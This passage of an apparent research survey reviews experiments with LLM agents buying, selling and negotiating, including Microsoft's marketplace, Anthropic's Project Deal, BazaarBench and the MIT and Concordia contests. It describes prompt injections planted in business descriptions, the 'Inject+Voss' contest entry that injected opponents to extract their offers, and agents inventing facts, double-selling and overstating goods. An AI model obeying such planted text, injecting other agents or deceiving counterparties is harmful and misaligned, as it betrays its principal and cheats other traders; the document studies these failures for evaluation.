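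For a simple order like hers, the scaffold could avoid the problem by having the language model find out what each restaurant offers and then letting a few lines of ordinary code make the choice. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), which studies a market where AI agents bid for the right to answer users' questions, offers some support for such plain rules. Bidders have an incentive to bid less than a job is worth to them, so the job can go to the wrong agent. In simulations, however, the resulting losses were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case, because competition kept the winning bids high. But that market compares agents by bid and expected quality, and many choices are harder to reduce to numbers.

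A waiting period may also be unnecessary. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) models a buyer that has to open all its negotiations before any seller has replied, and so must decide how many sellers to approach at once. The paper's results depend on the buyer having only this one chance to open negotiations. If it could retry a failed negotiation immediately at negligible cost, approaching sellers one at a time would be at least as good. An agent ordering dinner can often decline a $22 offer and write to another restaurant. The problem is that it doesn't, and a waiting period is only one way to change that.

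Telling the agent to behave differently is easier, but the evidence that it works is mixed. When Allouah and colleagues instructed their shopping agents to ignore position, items at the top of the page kept most of their advantage. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made the agents considerably more price-sensitive, although some position bias remained. When Takenami and colleagues warned buyers, the buyers likewise recovered only part of what a high opening price had cost them. An instruction seems to work better when it gives the agent something to look for, such as a low price, than when it only names a bias to avoid.

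Training might do more. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a seller's agent to bargain with three buyers at once, all of whom had to open with similarly low bids of $9.00 to $10.50. The untrained agent concentrated on the buyer who had bid $10.50 and never approached the other two, one of whom could have paid $40.11. After training, the agent spent its first three turns quoting the full price of $34.99 to each buyer. One raised their bid from $10.45 to $18, which showed that they could pay well above their opening bid, and the agent held out until they offered $32.50. It captured 84.7% of the available surplus, against 1.5% for the untrained agent. These figures come from individual transcripts chosen as illustrations. They concern a seller, but a buyer's agent would also need to sound out every seller before settling.

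No one has published results from testing these remedies in the marketplace. Such tests would be straightforward, as long as the experimenters gave the agents offers that differed in price and quality and measured how much welfare each remedy recovered.

### False claims and planted instructions

The manipulation tests asked if a business could win customers by lying in the description it shows in the search results. Bansal and colleagues wrote one honest version as a control and five dishonest ones:

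- false credentials, such as restaurant awards and official certifications that the business never received
- false popularity, with invented reviews and customer numbers
- fear of rivals, with warnings that nearby restaurants were contaminated and might cause food poisoning
- a basic prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads that poses as an instruction to it, in this case an order to always choose this restaurant
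- a strong prompt injection, which posed as an emergency alert, accused named competitors of health violations and fraud, and told agents not to contact them

Human advertisers have long used the first three tactics. An agent that believes a false award is wrong about the restaurant, but one that obeys a planted instruction is confused about who it works for, because it treats a seller's text as if it came from its principal or the people who run the market.

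The researchers then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulating business and how many went to the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all five tactics. This result is listed under Sonnet 4 in the announcement's text, but under Sonnet 4.5 in its chart and in the paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted every tactic except the strong injection, which reduced the average among restaurants to 1.6 payments. That figure most likely refers to the honest restaurants, because payments to the manipulating one would have risen.

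According to the paper, GPT-4.1 was about as resistant as Gemini. It was significantly more vulnerable according to a caption in the announcement, but the chart under that caption shows GPT-4o, not GPT-4.1, so the caption may name the wrong model.

GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable to manipulation. Under prompt injection, they often sent all their payments to the manipulating business. GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B also paid it more when it only made false claims about awards or popularity. Qwen3-14B paid manipulators very little, but it paid hardly anyone, so this isn't evidence of good judgement.

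Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 did well against manipulation even though both usually took the first offer, so resistance to one weakness doesn't imply resistance to the other. The manipulation measure is limited because it tracks who received the money, not what customers lost. A customer whose agent fell for a false award might still have got a suitable meal at a fair price.

All five attacks were fixed descriptions full of capital letters and alarming claims, and the attackers couldn't revise them after a failure. A real attacker could test a description on a popular shopping agent and rewrite it until it worked. Sonnet 4.5's near immunity is therefore good evidence that it could recognise crude manipulation, but weak evidence that it would resist a seller that had studied it.

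The mock shop gives some idea of what subtler changes can achieve. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent features. In three quarters of the cases, sales didn't change significantly. In the rest, the gains could be large. One phone cover's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases rose by 23.6 percentage points, and a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8. The rewriting agent made only one attempt and didn't see how its new text performed. Since it was not supposed to lie, a market rule against false claims would not have stopped it.

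Ignoring every claim of quality is also a poor defense for an agent, because some claims are true and useful. In the mock shop, labeling a product as the platform's overall pick raised a 10% chance of selection to 24.3% with Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini. Trusting that label is reasonable if only the platform can award it. Microsoft's restaurants listed awards in their own descriptions, where an agent had no way to tell real awards from false ones. No restaurant in the test had real awards, so an agent that ignored all credentials would have scored as well as one that could identify the false ones.

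### Making false claims expensive

Adding reviews to the marketplace may not be enough to keep sellers honest. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with GPT-4o agents as both sellers and buyers. Each seller chose to make high- or low-quality goods and decided how to describe them, while buyers learned the true quality only after paying. Buyers could then leave a positive or negative rating, which became visible some rounds later. With ratings alone, the sellers still misrepresented their goods.

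The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, which they call a warrant. A buyer who suspects a lie can pay a small fee to challenge it. If the claim proves false, the seller loses the deposit to the buyer. Suppose a seller makes a poor item for $5 and sells it as a good one for $20, a profit of $15. If the seller had staked $18 on the claim, a buyer's challenge would turn that profit into a $3 loss. An honest seller risks nothing by staking the same amount, so buyers can treat a missing deposit as a warning sign.

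Lei and colleagues found that these deposits reduced deception, and that they kept welfare higher and more stable when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure. However, the buyers and sellers all ran on a single 2024 model, and the simulated market could always establish an item's true quality once a buyer challenged it. A restaurant could stake a deposit on having live music, which a diner can check, but hardly on serving the best tacos in town. Deposits also don't protect against the basic prompt injection, because it gives the agent an order and makes no claim that a buyer could challenge.

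## Project Deal: Claude agents trading employees' real belongings

The restaurants and customers in Microsoft's marketplace were simulated. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long second-hand market in which agents bargained over real things that its employees owned and would have to hand over afterwards. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, explains how the market worked and what happened when some people had a weaker agent than others without knowing it.

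### From an interview to a deal

Sixty-nine employees in the San Francisco office volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they hoped to buy, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became their agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. At the end, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

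The agents traded in Slack, the company's chat program. Software picked agents at random, and the chosen agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Offers had no set format, unlike the structured proposals in Microsoft's marketplace. Agents couldn't consult their principals once trading began, so nobody could correct a misunderstanding. One employee's agent inferred his taste from a short interview, which evidently didn't mention the snowboard he already owned, and bought him the same one.

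In the market whose trades were honored, agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

### Four copies of one market

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an equal chance of running on Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One all-Opus market was the real one. Employees could watch one all-Opus market and one mixed market on Slack, but they didn't know which was real or how the two differed.

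The random draw matters because people who pay for a better model might also own better things or set higher prices. If they earned more, nobody could tell whether the model was the reason. With a draw, the model a person gets doesn't depend on their belongings or prices. Some people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could also compare the same person's results with each model. That comparison uses only these people, who would be about half of the 69 if both draws were even.

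Comparing the models on price requires accounting for the item, because a snowboard costs more than a bag of ping-pong balls whichever model sells it. Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. A lab-grown ruby, for instance, sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $35 with Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. Anthropic used a statistical model with a separate base price for each item to estimate how much an Opus seller or an Opus buyer changed the price. The all-Opus markets provided more prices for each item.

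The draw decided who had Opus but not which deals took place, and Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. For the person selling the ruby, though, an agent that finds a buyer willing to pay more is as useful as one that haggles better.

### What the stronger model gained

The p-values below give the chance of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

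| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The increase in the chance of a sale with Opus narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, so it is better read as weak evidence of an advantage than as evidence of none.

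The price differences are small in dollars but not relative to the prices of the items. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so an Opus seller gained about 13% of the mean price and an Opus buyer saved about 12%. These effects add up when a strong agent trades with a weak one, so an item would cost an estimated $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus.

Anthropic also reports that deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, against $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated $2.45 effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two averages cover different goods, so the $2.45 estimate is the better guide.

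These price gains were losses for the colleagues on the other side of the deal. The extra deals might not have come at anyone's expense if Opus found trades that nobody would otherwise have made, but an Opus agent might also have bought a bike that a Haiku agent would have bought a little later. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199 (782 deals across all four). Giving everyone Opus therefore didn't lead to unusually many deals in the real market, which suggests that some of the extra deals in the mixed markets came at the expense of people with Haiku.

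### Was the loss unnoticed or just small?

After trading ended, Anthropic showed the employees their results from all four markets and asked for their opinions before revealing which market was real. Employees rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who ranked their results and had used each model in one of the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and worries that losers in real markets might not notice either.

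The survey is too small to establish this. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if two thirds of all such people preferred Opus, a sample of this size would reach that number less than half the time. People also rated their satisfaction with Opus deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale. That difference wasn't significant either, but the data are compatible with a true difference from about 0.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher.

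The fairness scores may also hide a difference. If the ends of the scale stood for "unfair to the buyer" and "unfair to the seller", Opus would push scores one way when selling and the other when buying, and the average would stay near 4. A fair price also may not be the best one available, since a seller could reasonably think $35 was fair for a ruby and still prefer $65. The ratings covered only completed deals, so they couldn't reflect the two deals that a person with Haiku missed.

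The loss may have been too small to care about. In the real market, the average person made 2.7 purchases and 2.7 sales. At the estimated price differences, having Haiku would have cost that person about $14 over the week, out of a $100 budget they had been given. Many sellers mainly wanted to get rid of things, and a person could prefer getting the right book to saving a few dollars. People exchanged goods only for deals made in the all-Opus market, so nobody had to go through with a deal made by Haiku.

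So there is good evidence that people lost out, but not that they couldn't see it. The worry that people won't notice a loss is more plausible for ordinary purchases, where nobody is shown what another agent would have achieved. Someone who pays 12% too much for a used car may never find out, even though the sum matters to them.

### Instructions to bargain hard

Some employees asked their agents to be friendly, since they would be dealing with colleagues. Others wanted them to start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, and found no significant effect on whether their items sold. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Once the researchers accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive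 buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

Anthropic concludes from this that model quality mattered much more than instructions, but the data don't justify such a strong comparison. The estimate for aggressive buyers is so imprecise that they could have saved about $3 per item, more than the benefit of having Opus as the buyer. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for toughness may have differed in other ways. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that dominant prompts in the MIT negotiation competition helped agents claim more within the deals they reached, and that warmth also improved outcomes.

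An instruction may need to change an agent's goals as well as its manner. An employee in Project Deal who told an agent to "negotiate hard" had not told it whether to risk losing the bike. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* told both buyer and seller agents how much each round of delay would reduce the value of a deal to each side. With a patience of 0.9, a profit of $100 agreed in the second round counted as $90, and with a patience of 0.4 it counted as $40. Buyers took 70.9% of the gains when they were the patient side and 40.2% when the seller was. Patience affected the split far more than the strength of the model did, although all the factors in that comparison together explained only about 15% of the variation.

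### When the models come from different companies

Both models in Project Deal came from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents in open use will vary more in their behavior than those in its experiments, partly because they presumably "won't all be Claudes". Several other experiments have paired models from different companies, but the agents acted for simulated principals.

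*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in negotiations over real electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the estimated wholesale cost, and only the buyer received the budget.

To measure how much money a weak agent loses, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 bargain with itself as a baseline, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models. Weak sellers got about 9.5% less on average, while weak buyers paid roughly 2% more. These percentages refer to the price, so the effect on profit can be much larger. If a shop buys a laptop for $800 and would normally sell it for $1,000, a 9.5% lower price costs it $95, or nearly half its profit.

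The seller's model mattered more in other pairings too. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In Project Deal, the buyer's and seller's models mattered about equally, possibly because an agent selling a used bike has no known retail price to defend, as a shop's agent does.

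Weak agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. When Zhu and colleagues gave buyers more money than the retail price, some buyers revealed their budget early. Sellers then raised their price towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. This kind of loss has little to do with haggling skill, and a scaffold could prevent it by refusing any payment above the listed price.

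GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 are hard to compare because they differ in age and maker as well as strength. A cleaner test used six sizes of Qwen2.5, which bargained with one another and with DeepSeek-R1. Larger versions generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found the same pattern with newer OpenAI models. When the weaker GPT-5-mini bought from GPT-5.2, it got 35.2% of the gains, and when GPT-5.2 was the buyer, it got 52.3%. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly by holding out longer.

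The pattern was less clear across companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 66.7% of the gains when it bought from other companies' best models and 47.9% when it sold to them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller, although markets where it traded with itself created almost all the possible value. The paper concludes that a capable model's advantage in dividing the gains does not hold across companies. But its cross-company tests paired only each company's best model, so they show only that models of similar standing can bargain very differently. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a weak model often can't bargain as well as a strong one from another company.

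A fixed opponent makes models easier to compare. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated online businesses and bargained with suppliers that followed set rules. On a scale where accepting the supplier's opening price scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.596. The choice of model affected the score about four times as much as the type of supplier did, but a model's rank could still move by up to thirteen places depending on the supplier's behaviour.

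What the agents know about each other matters as well. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had a buyer and a seller alternate offers for one item. In one condition the agents knew only whether a profitable deal was possible, and in another they knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value exactly. The researchers scored each deal by how evenly it divided the gains:

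evenness = 4 × (value − price) × (price − cost) ÷ (value − cost)²

If a bike cost the seller $40 and is worth $80 to the buyer, a price of $60 scores 1, a price of $75 scores 0.44, and a price of $80 scores 0. Failed negotiations also score 0.

With up to six messages, exact information raised the agreement rate between copies of Grok 4.7 from 80% to 100% but lowered the average evenness of their deals from 0.89 to 0.17. The agent that went first took most of the gains. Grok sellers got 98.7% of the gains when they went first and 17.4% when they went second. By contrast, GPT-6 Sol's overall score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 with exact information.

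Erdogan and colleagues then paired four models from different companies. When the possible gains were small, exact information improved the bargaining score for every pair. When the gains were large, it lowered the score by 13 to 28 percentage points for all three pairs that included GPT-5.1. The results average over both ways of assigning the roles, so they don't show which model in each pair bargained better. But they suggest that Opus's advantage over Haiku might have been larger or smaller if the agents had known each other's limits. A buyer that lets slip its principal's highest price, as some did in Zhu and colleagues' study, gives the seller that information in the middle of a negotiation.

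### Colleagues, deadlines and fraud

Project Deal was also a friendly market. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered, and they would meet the people they traded with in person. Nobody's income depended on a sale, and Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. No one planted instructions in a listing or tried to sell something they didn't have.

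The agents sometimes made things up. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The invention did no harm, and the outing went ahead, but a made-up claim about a bike's brakes could be dangerous.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under more pressure in a simulated second-hand market of 100 agents, with invented owners and goods from eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, the researchers copied the market and, in each copy, put one of five OpenAI or DeepSeek models in charge of the same 20 agents for another week. Those agents kept ordinary instructions in some copies, also had sales targets and deadlines in others, and were told to exploit other traders in the rest. The simulator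 recorded each item's owner and true condition, so the researchers could check the agents' claims.

All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer even under ordinary instructions, and deadlines made each do so more often. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was missing or its condition was overstated. Instructions to exploit others raised this to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from items the sellers had never held.

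In that setting, the agent that earns the most for its principal may be the most dishonest one, so higher sale prices alone would be a poor measure of quality. The size of the problem depends partly on the platform. Wang and colleagues' platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, which made double-selling easier than on a site that does, whereas Project Deal's sellers had to bring the goods to the office.

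## Two contests between agents written by outsiders

The employees in Project Deal could tell their agents how to bargain, but Anthropic built the agents. Two contests asked outsiders to design agents. MIT researchers ran a bargaining competition, and the Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference, tested cooperation with unfamiliar partners. In each contest, the organisers ran every entry on the same language model, so the entries differed only in what their designers had written.

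### How the MIT competition worked

*Advancing AI Negotiations*, by Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, describes a contest in which each entrant wrote a prompt, instructions that had to work for either side of any negotiation. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from professional negotiators to people with no background in computing. They could practise by having their own agents haggle over a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. The organisers then told entrants how they had done, and 197 people submitted prompts for the final.

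Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers first told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, an instruction that had made agents follow the entrants' advice more closely in pilot tests. They then gave it a role and the facts of the case, followed by the entrant's prompt.

The final had three scenarios. In one, the agents negotiated only the price of a used chair, so every dollar the seller gained was a dollar the buyer lost. The other two, an employment contract and a rental contract, covered several issues that the two sides valued differently. Suppose a tenant cares mostly about the move-in date and a landlord mostly about the length of the lease. If each gives way on the issue they care less about, both do better than if they split the difference on both.

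Each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role, so no agent could do well just by drawing easy opponents. With 197 agents, there were 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per scenario, and the two rounds together produced 180,098.

Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on four measures:

- value claimed, which was how far the price beat the agent's alternative of trading with a used-furniture shop, or the agent's own points in a contract negotiation
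- value created, the two sides' points added together (contracts only)
- the other agent's satisfaction with the outcome, the process and the relationship
- efficiency, meaning how few messages the agents needed

An agent that failed to reach a deal received nothing in a price negotiation and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in a contract negotiation.

### Warmth, dominance and the value of closing a deal

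The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness and assertiveness). One of them also rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and the two sets of scores agreed well. The table below uses their regression results to show how much more or less an agent claimed if its prompt scored 50 points higher on one trait. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

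| Scenario | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | −$1* | +$0.50* |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1* | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points* | +28 points |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | −17 points* | +10 points* |

Warm agents earned more because they reached agreement more often. They asked more questions, thanked the other side more and used more positive language, all of which were associated with closing deals. Within completed deals they usually earned less than colder agents, but not necessarily because they conceded too much. A warm agent may close a deal with a stubborn opponent where a colder agent would have got nothing. Such deals lower the average for completed deals but are still better than no deal.

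The evidence about dominance is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues report that dominant agents claimed more value in price negotiations, but this was true only for the chair, not the table. They also describe dominant agents as prone to impasse, yet dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four scenarios. The title of MIT Sloan's press release, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, is therefore only half right, because coldness hurt agents' results but dominance alone did not.

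Together, the two traits explained 1% or less of the variation in what an agent claimed in a single negotiation. Much of the rest presumably came from the opponent and the role. But a small edge adds up over hundreds of negotiations, and an extra 226 points in the rental scenario is slightly more than one standard deviation of the agents' average scores. Entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, however, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. In Project Deal, where people also chose their own instructions, aggressive bargaining made no significant difference. A cleaner test would change only the tone of the same prompts.

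The measure of value created also depends almost entirely on the deal rate. A failed rental negotiation gave the two sides 1,000 points between them, while a completed one gave them about 5,470, with little variation. An agent that closed 39% of its negotiations, the lowest rate in that scenario, should therefore average about 2,740 points, and one that closed 87%, the highest, about 4,890. The lowest and highest averages in the competition were 2,708 and 4,891. The paper takes this wide range as a sign that some agents were much better at finding trades that benefit both sides. Given how closely the deal rate predicts these averages, though, nearly all agents probably found such trades whenever they reached a deal, and the better agents reached deals more often.

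Satisfaction follows the same pattern, since agents that got a deal gave nearly identical ratings whoever they had dealt with. These ratings came from language models, though the researchers checked the method on 228 transcripts from people and found a correlation of 0.58 with the people's own ratings. Three of the four measures therefore heavily reward an agent for not walking away. Staying makes sense in a game where almost any deal beats no deal, but it would be a poor strategy for a buyer who can easily find the same chair elsewhere at a good price.

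Entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the preliminary results. Warm agents had done better in that round, but among the 157 people whose prompts the researchers could compare across both rounds, the average prompt then became less warm and more dominant. The deal rate for a single-price negotiation fell from 75% for the table in the first round to 68% for the chair in the second. The tougher prompts may have contributed to this, but the table and chair also had different prices and alternatives.

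### A prompt that attacked and a prompt that prepared

One of the best agents at claiming value, "Inject+Voss", combined a prompt injection with a tactic from Chris Voss, who wrote a popular book on negotiation. It first used the injection to get the other agent to reveal the offers it was prepared to make, which a human negotiator would be unlikely to do. When the other agent later proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked "how am I supposed to do that?" and waited for a better offer.

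The attacking agent's victims rated it badly, and it finished in the bottom 12% for satisfaction. The overall ranking balanced value claimed against satisfaction, so it lost the competition because of the attack. In a market where agents never leave ratings, nothing would have offset its gains from the attack.

The prompt that earned the most contract points instructed its agent to prepare before speaking and to keep that preparation hidden. The agent worked out its role and goals, estimated how much each issue was worth, set a range of acceptable terms and a walk-away point, considered what the other side probably wanted, and compared several strategies. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and second overall for satisfaction.

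Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as evidence that writing out reasoning step by step lets an agent prepare more thoroughly than most people do. That fits the result, but the prompt combined planning with secrecy, and the competition didn't test them separately. The advantage may also have shrunk since, because many newer models reason at length before they answer without being told to.

### Concordia's game master

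The Concordia contest dealt with looser situations than negotiations over a chair, where anyone can check the price. Examples include friends choosing a pub and workers deciding whether to strike. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results.

Concordia is open-source software from Google DeepMind for running stories in text. An agent playing a fruit merchant, for example, receives a description of what the merchant sees and remembers, and replies in ordinary sentences with what the merchant tries to do. A game master, which works like the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game, decides whether the attempt succeeds, tells everyone present what happened and works out the scores. The agent can try anything it can put into words. But this freedom means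 a language model has to turn the story into a score, and it can misread the story.

The contest used five kinds of situation:

- Haggling: two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- Pub coordination: friends want to end up in the same pub but prefer different ones, and a pub may turn out to be closed.
- Labour action: workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning.
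- State formation: the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to satisfy their own villagers.
- Reality show: contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The organisers built these situations so that an agent would normally do well only by finding gains it could share with others. They could then use an agent's payoff to measure how well it cooperated. The measure is imperfect, since a worker who stays at work while everyone else strikes may get both the day's wage and the later pay rise. Smith and colleagues acknowledge such temptations but say that giving in to them usually lowered the agent's own score as well.

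Entrants submitted the scaffold, which could include prompts and code for memory, calculations and rules of conduct. All entries ran on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and a cap on model calls per step kept anyone from winning by using more computing power. The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

### Meeting unfamiliar partners

For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with new settings, player counts and partners. They had written these partners to follow recognisable human habits. Some cooperated with everyone, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did.

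As in Melting Pot, each agent played both in the minority, among the organisers' characters, and in the majority, alongside copies of itself. In the labour scenario, an agent in the minority has to notice that its colleagues are about to strike and join them. With copies of the agent in the majority, the scenario can test whether a cooperative group holds together when some members won't cooperate.

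The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest score possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. It is hard to tell how bad this is because nobody ran people through the same scenarios, and a perfect score may be impossible with stubborn partners. A more informative comparison is with the "rational agent", a baseline in the rankings, which only five entries significantly outperformed. Most of the others did about as well as the baseline or worse, despite two months of work.

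Several teams told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been fitted too closely to those scenarios. It is unclear how much of the drop in scores was due to the new partners, because the settings changed at the same time. Separating the two effects would require running the same scenario with old and new partners.

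Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade, and the weakest entries were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

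These labels can't always isolate a skill. In the list of situations, only the reality show is labeled for following conventions, and only the pub scenario is labeled for coordination. Agents that struggled in the pub scenario may have been bad at coordinating, or they may have been confused by the closures.

The logs also contain plainer failures, in which agents got distracted from their task or lost track of their goals. In one haggling game, an entry playing a merchant called Maeve Parsnipvale told a buyer that she had paid two coins for each of her bruised apples and would sell them for one and a half. If that was her real cost, she was offering to sell at a loss. A language model that the researchers used to summarise behaviour described her style as adaptable, patient and pragmatic, which shows that such summaries can make a bad bargain sound like cooperation.

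### The favourite that finished last

After the first ranking, the top five entries and the baseline agent played one another. The first-ranked entry, in2ai_megamind, finished last, just below the baseline. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had ranked fourth.

| Agent | Rating in the first ranking | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
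| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The leader of the first ranking would be expected to outscore the eventual winner, then in fourth place, only about 53% of the time, so it isn't surprising that the order changed. But in2ai_megamind also fell from well above the baseline to slightly below it, and three other ways of counting the results had placed it first or joint first among all entries.

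The most likely reason is that the agents' partners changed. The first ranking depended mostly on interactions with characters written by the organisers, while the final was played among agents that other teams had designed to win. An agent can handle a stubborn scripted character well and still do badly against a rival that plans ahead. With six agents and one final, chance could also explain part of the fall. Either way, a developer who used the first ranking to predict which agent would do best among other developers' agents would have picked the wrong one.

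### Changing the design and changing the model

Most testbeds run different models in the same scaffold, but these contests ran different agent designs on the same model, which shows how much design alone can change the results. At MIT, the worst agent claimed an average of $9.80 in the chair negotiation and the best claimed $49.13, though both ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the table round, deal rates ranged from 9% to 96%. Testing a model with a single prompt therefore samples only one point in a range of that size.

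The contests can't show whether the best designs would still be the best on another model. A prompt may win because it makes up for a weakness that only GPT-4o-mini has. The opponents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they all shared whatever flaw made Inject+Voss's attack work. The benefit of warmth may also partly reflect how that model responds to friendly messages. Smith and colleagues report a related problem with Gemma, which sometimes produced meaningless output or failed to carry out the strategy in an entrant's code, so that a good scaffold would get a poor score.

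Combining both approaches would show whether the best prompt depends on the model. Running ten prompts on each of five models would make 50 agents, and a full round-robin in which each pair negotiated twice, swapping roles, would take 2,450 negotiations per scenario. Designers could rely on prompts that won on every model. But if each model had its own best prompt, a ranking of models on a shared scaffold would mostly reflect how well each model happened to suit that scaffold.

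The organisers of both contests chose small models partly to save money, but cost is now a smaller obstacle. At the message lengths and prices listed in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, all 38,612 chair negotiations would have cost about $35 with GPT-4o-mini and about $500 with the much larger GPT-4o.

### Contests that accept complete agents

Other contests let entrants design more of the agent themselves. The oldest still running is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), held every year since 2010, most recently in 2026. In ANAC's league for two-agent negotiations, the *Automated Negotiation League*, agents earn points for the agreement they reach and for how well they mislead their opponent about what they want. In the MIT contest, an agent lost points if its opponent felt badly treated. The best agent in one contest could easily do poorly in the other, so a list of winning tactics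 is of little use without the scoring rules. ANAC also has a league in which agents negotiate with people, and that league's 2026 edition ended in August, according to ANAC's *HAN* (2026).

The GLEE Competition (2026), also held in August, let human players and agents written by outsiders compete in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games for $6,000 in prizes. Its leaderboard also lists models that the organisers ran themselves, which are a useful reference point. But the leaderboard ranks each account by its highest-rated agent. An account with ten equally good agents would tend to rank above an account with only one such agent, because the highest of ten noisy ratings usually overstates an agent's skill.

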